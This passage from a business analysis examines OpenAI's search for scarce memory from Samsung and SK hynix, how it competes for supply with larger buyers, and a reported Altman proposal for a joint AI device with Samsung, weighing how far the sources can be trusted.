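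A lack of computing capacity also limits what OpenAI can earn. In September, it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan because demand for its Astra model exceeded capacity, TechRadar reports. Expensive memory can still be worth buying when customers are waiting. This is the best argument for a long contract, but the argument depends on demand staying strong for five years.

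### The other buyers

Bloomberg reports that the five biggest builders of AI data centres plan to spend more than $3 trillion in the coming years. Microsoft invested $45.2 billion in its latest quarter, about four and a half times OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter. About three-quarters of that went on short-lived equipment such as processors. A company of this size can pay a large advance from its own income, so it is a safer customer for Samsung than OpenAI.

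AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, came to Seoul in early October for talks with Samsung and SK hynix, and spoke of planning three to five years ahead. She and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have each visited Korea twice since 2025. A photograph in 박's article on HBM prices shows that Huang signed an HBM4E wafer with the words "Please, make more!" on SK hynix's stand at a trade fair in Taipei in June 2026.

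Nvidia competes with OpenAI for memory but is also one of its suppliers, so OpenAI loses out mainly when it wants the memory for Jalapeño.

OpenAI has few alternatives to Samsung and SK hynix for memory. The two companies had about 64% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and about 83% of HBM revenue, according to TrendForce and Counterpoint Research figures that TechRadar cites. Samsung's share of DRAM revenue was 39.4%, against 24.9% for SK hynix, which had been ahead a year earlier. Samsung's lead in DRAM makes it even more important to a buyer that needs ordinary server memory as well as HBM.

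Samsung's own phone business is struggling with the cost of components. *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company's mobile and networks businesses lost 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter, while its chip division made a record profit. If Samsung's own phones get little relief, OpenAI is unlikely to get a discount for being a partner.

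TechRadar concludes that any new memory OpenAI secures will probably arrive late and cost more. That is reasonable for amounts beyond what OpenAI or Broadcom may already have booked. Samsung says its 2027 HBM is sold out, but some of that supply could be for OpenAI's chip. SK hynix's total through 2029 includes volumes that customers are still negotiating, so reports that call it "sold out" overstate its position.

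By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Samsung had announced a memory contract between them. Samsung has not named the ten customers with long-term agreements or the ten still negotiating. It told investors that those interested include cloud companies, server manufacturers and chip developers, so OpenAI, Broadcom or the companies that build OpenAI's servers could be among them.

Samsung also reported new 2nm foundry orders from large cloud companies and AI computing customers in the third quarter. Korea JoongAng Daily's account of the earnings call doesn't name any of them. The description could loosely fit OpenAI, but it fits many other companies better.

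### The proposal for a joint AI device

On 11 November, the Korean newspaper Financial News reported that Altman had proposed a joint device at the Yongin meeting. According to IT之家, a Samsung executive asked what kind of device would become people's AI companion, and Altman answered that it would be the next version of the smartphone. He said OpenAI wanted to work closely with Samsung to build it.

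The device he described would sense its surroundings and would not depend on separate apps. Its AI would gather information and manage the owner's affairs, online and in the physical world, while interrupting as little as possible. Altman said society as a whole would have to deal with the effects on privacy and with people who came to rely on AI too much.

He was less enthusiastic about smart glasses. IT之家 reported that he thought they could be very useful for work, but that people might feel uncomfortable talking to someone who is looking at them through a camera. Astera, a Russian outlet, reported a different objection, that prompts in the wearer's field of view could be distracting during a conversation. The two objections are easy to confuse in translation, so the exact wording of any of these reports may be unreliable.

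Financial News also reported Altman's claim that AI might make employees two or three times as productive if it only helped them with their existing work, but could raise productivity a hundredfold if it took over a whole process. A month earlier, Ho had promised that Samsung's staff would be able to do four times as much work.

For a hundredfold gain, employees would have to spend less than 1% of the original time checking results and making decisions. If they still have to spend 5%, the gain cannot exceed 20 times, however fast the AI is. Less than 1% may be possible for a routine task such as sorting invoices, but not where someone has to take responsibility for each decision.

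All accounts of the proposal trace back to a Financial News report on a closed meeting, so the Chinese, Russian and Polish versions do not independently confirm it. Samsung's statement about the meeting mentions new markets and business opportunities, but not a device. Astera notes that no signed agreement, division of roles or launch date has been reported. Tabletowo's headline, *Szef OpenAI tworzy "sojusz AI" z Samsungiem* ("OpenAI's head is creating an 'AI alliance' with Samsung"), is therefore premature.

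The setting is another reason for caution. Altman was answering a question from his hosts, and it would have been odd to tell a room of Samsung executives that OpenAI meant to replace the smartphone without them. He may have been making a serious offer or just being polite.

OpenAI plans to make hardware, though it has not confirmed its products. The most common rumour is of a speaker with a camera, developed with the former Apple designer Jony Ive. Tabletowo describes it as ring-shaped and 76 millimetres across, with parts that move by themselves and a possible price of $400. Such a speaker would need a processor and memory, but not a phone maker. The Korea Times says reports earlier in 2026 suggested that Samsung could supply its 2nm Exynos processors for OpenAI's devices, but that OpenAI had not confirmed its plans.

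Samsung could gain from selling such parts without having a stake in the product. Jointly developing a successor to the smartphone would be more awkward, because phones are among the main products of Samsung's DX division. A successful device could take sales from Galaxy phones, while OpenAI controlled the assistant that customers use every day. Samsung would want a say in that software, or a large share of the income, before it agreed.
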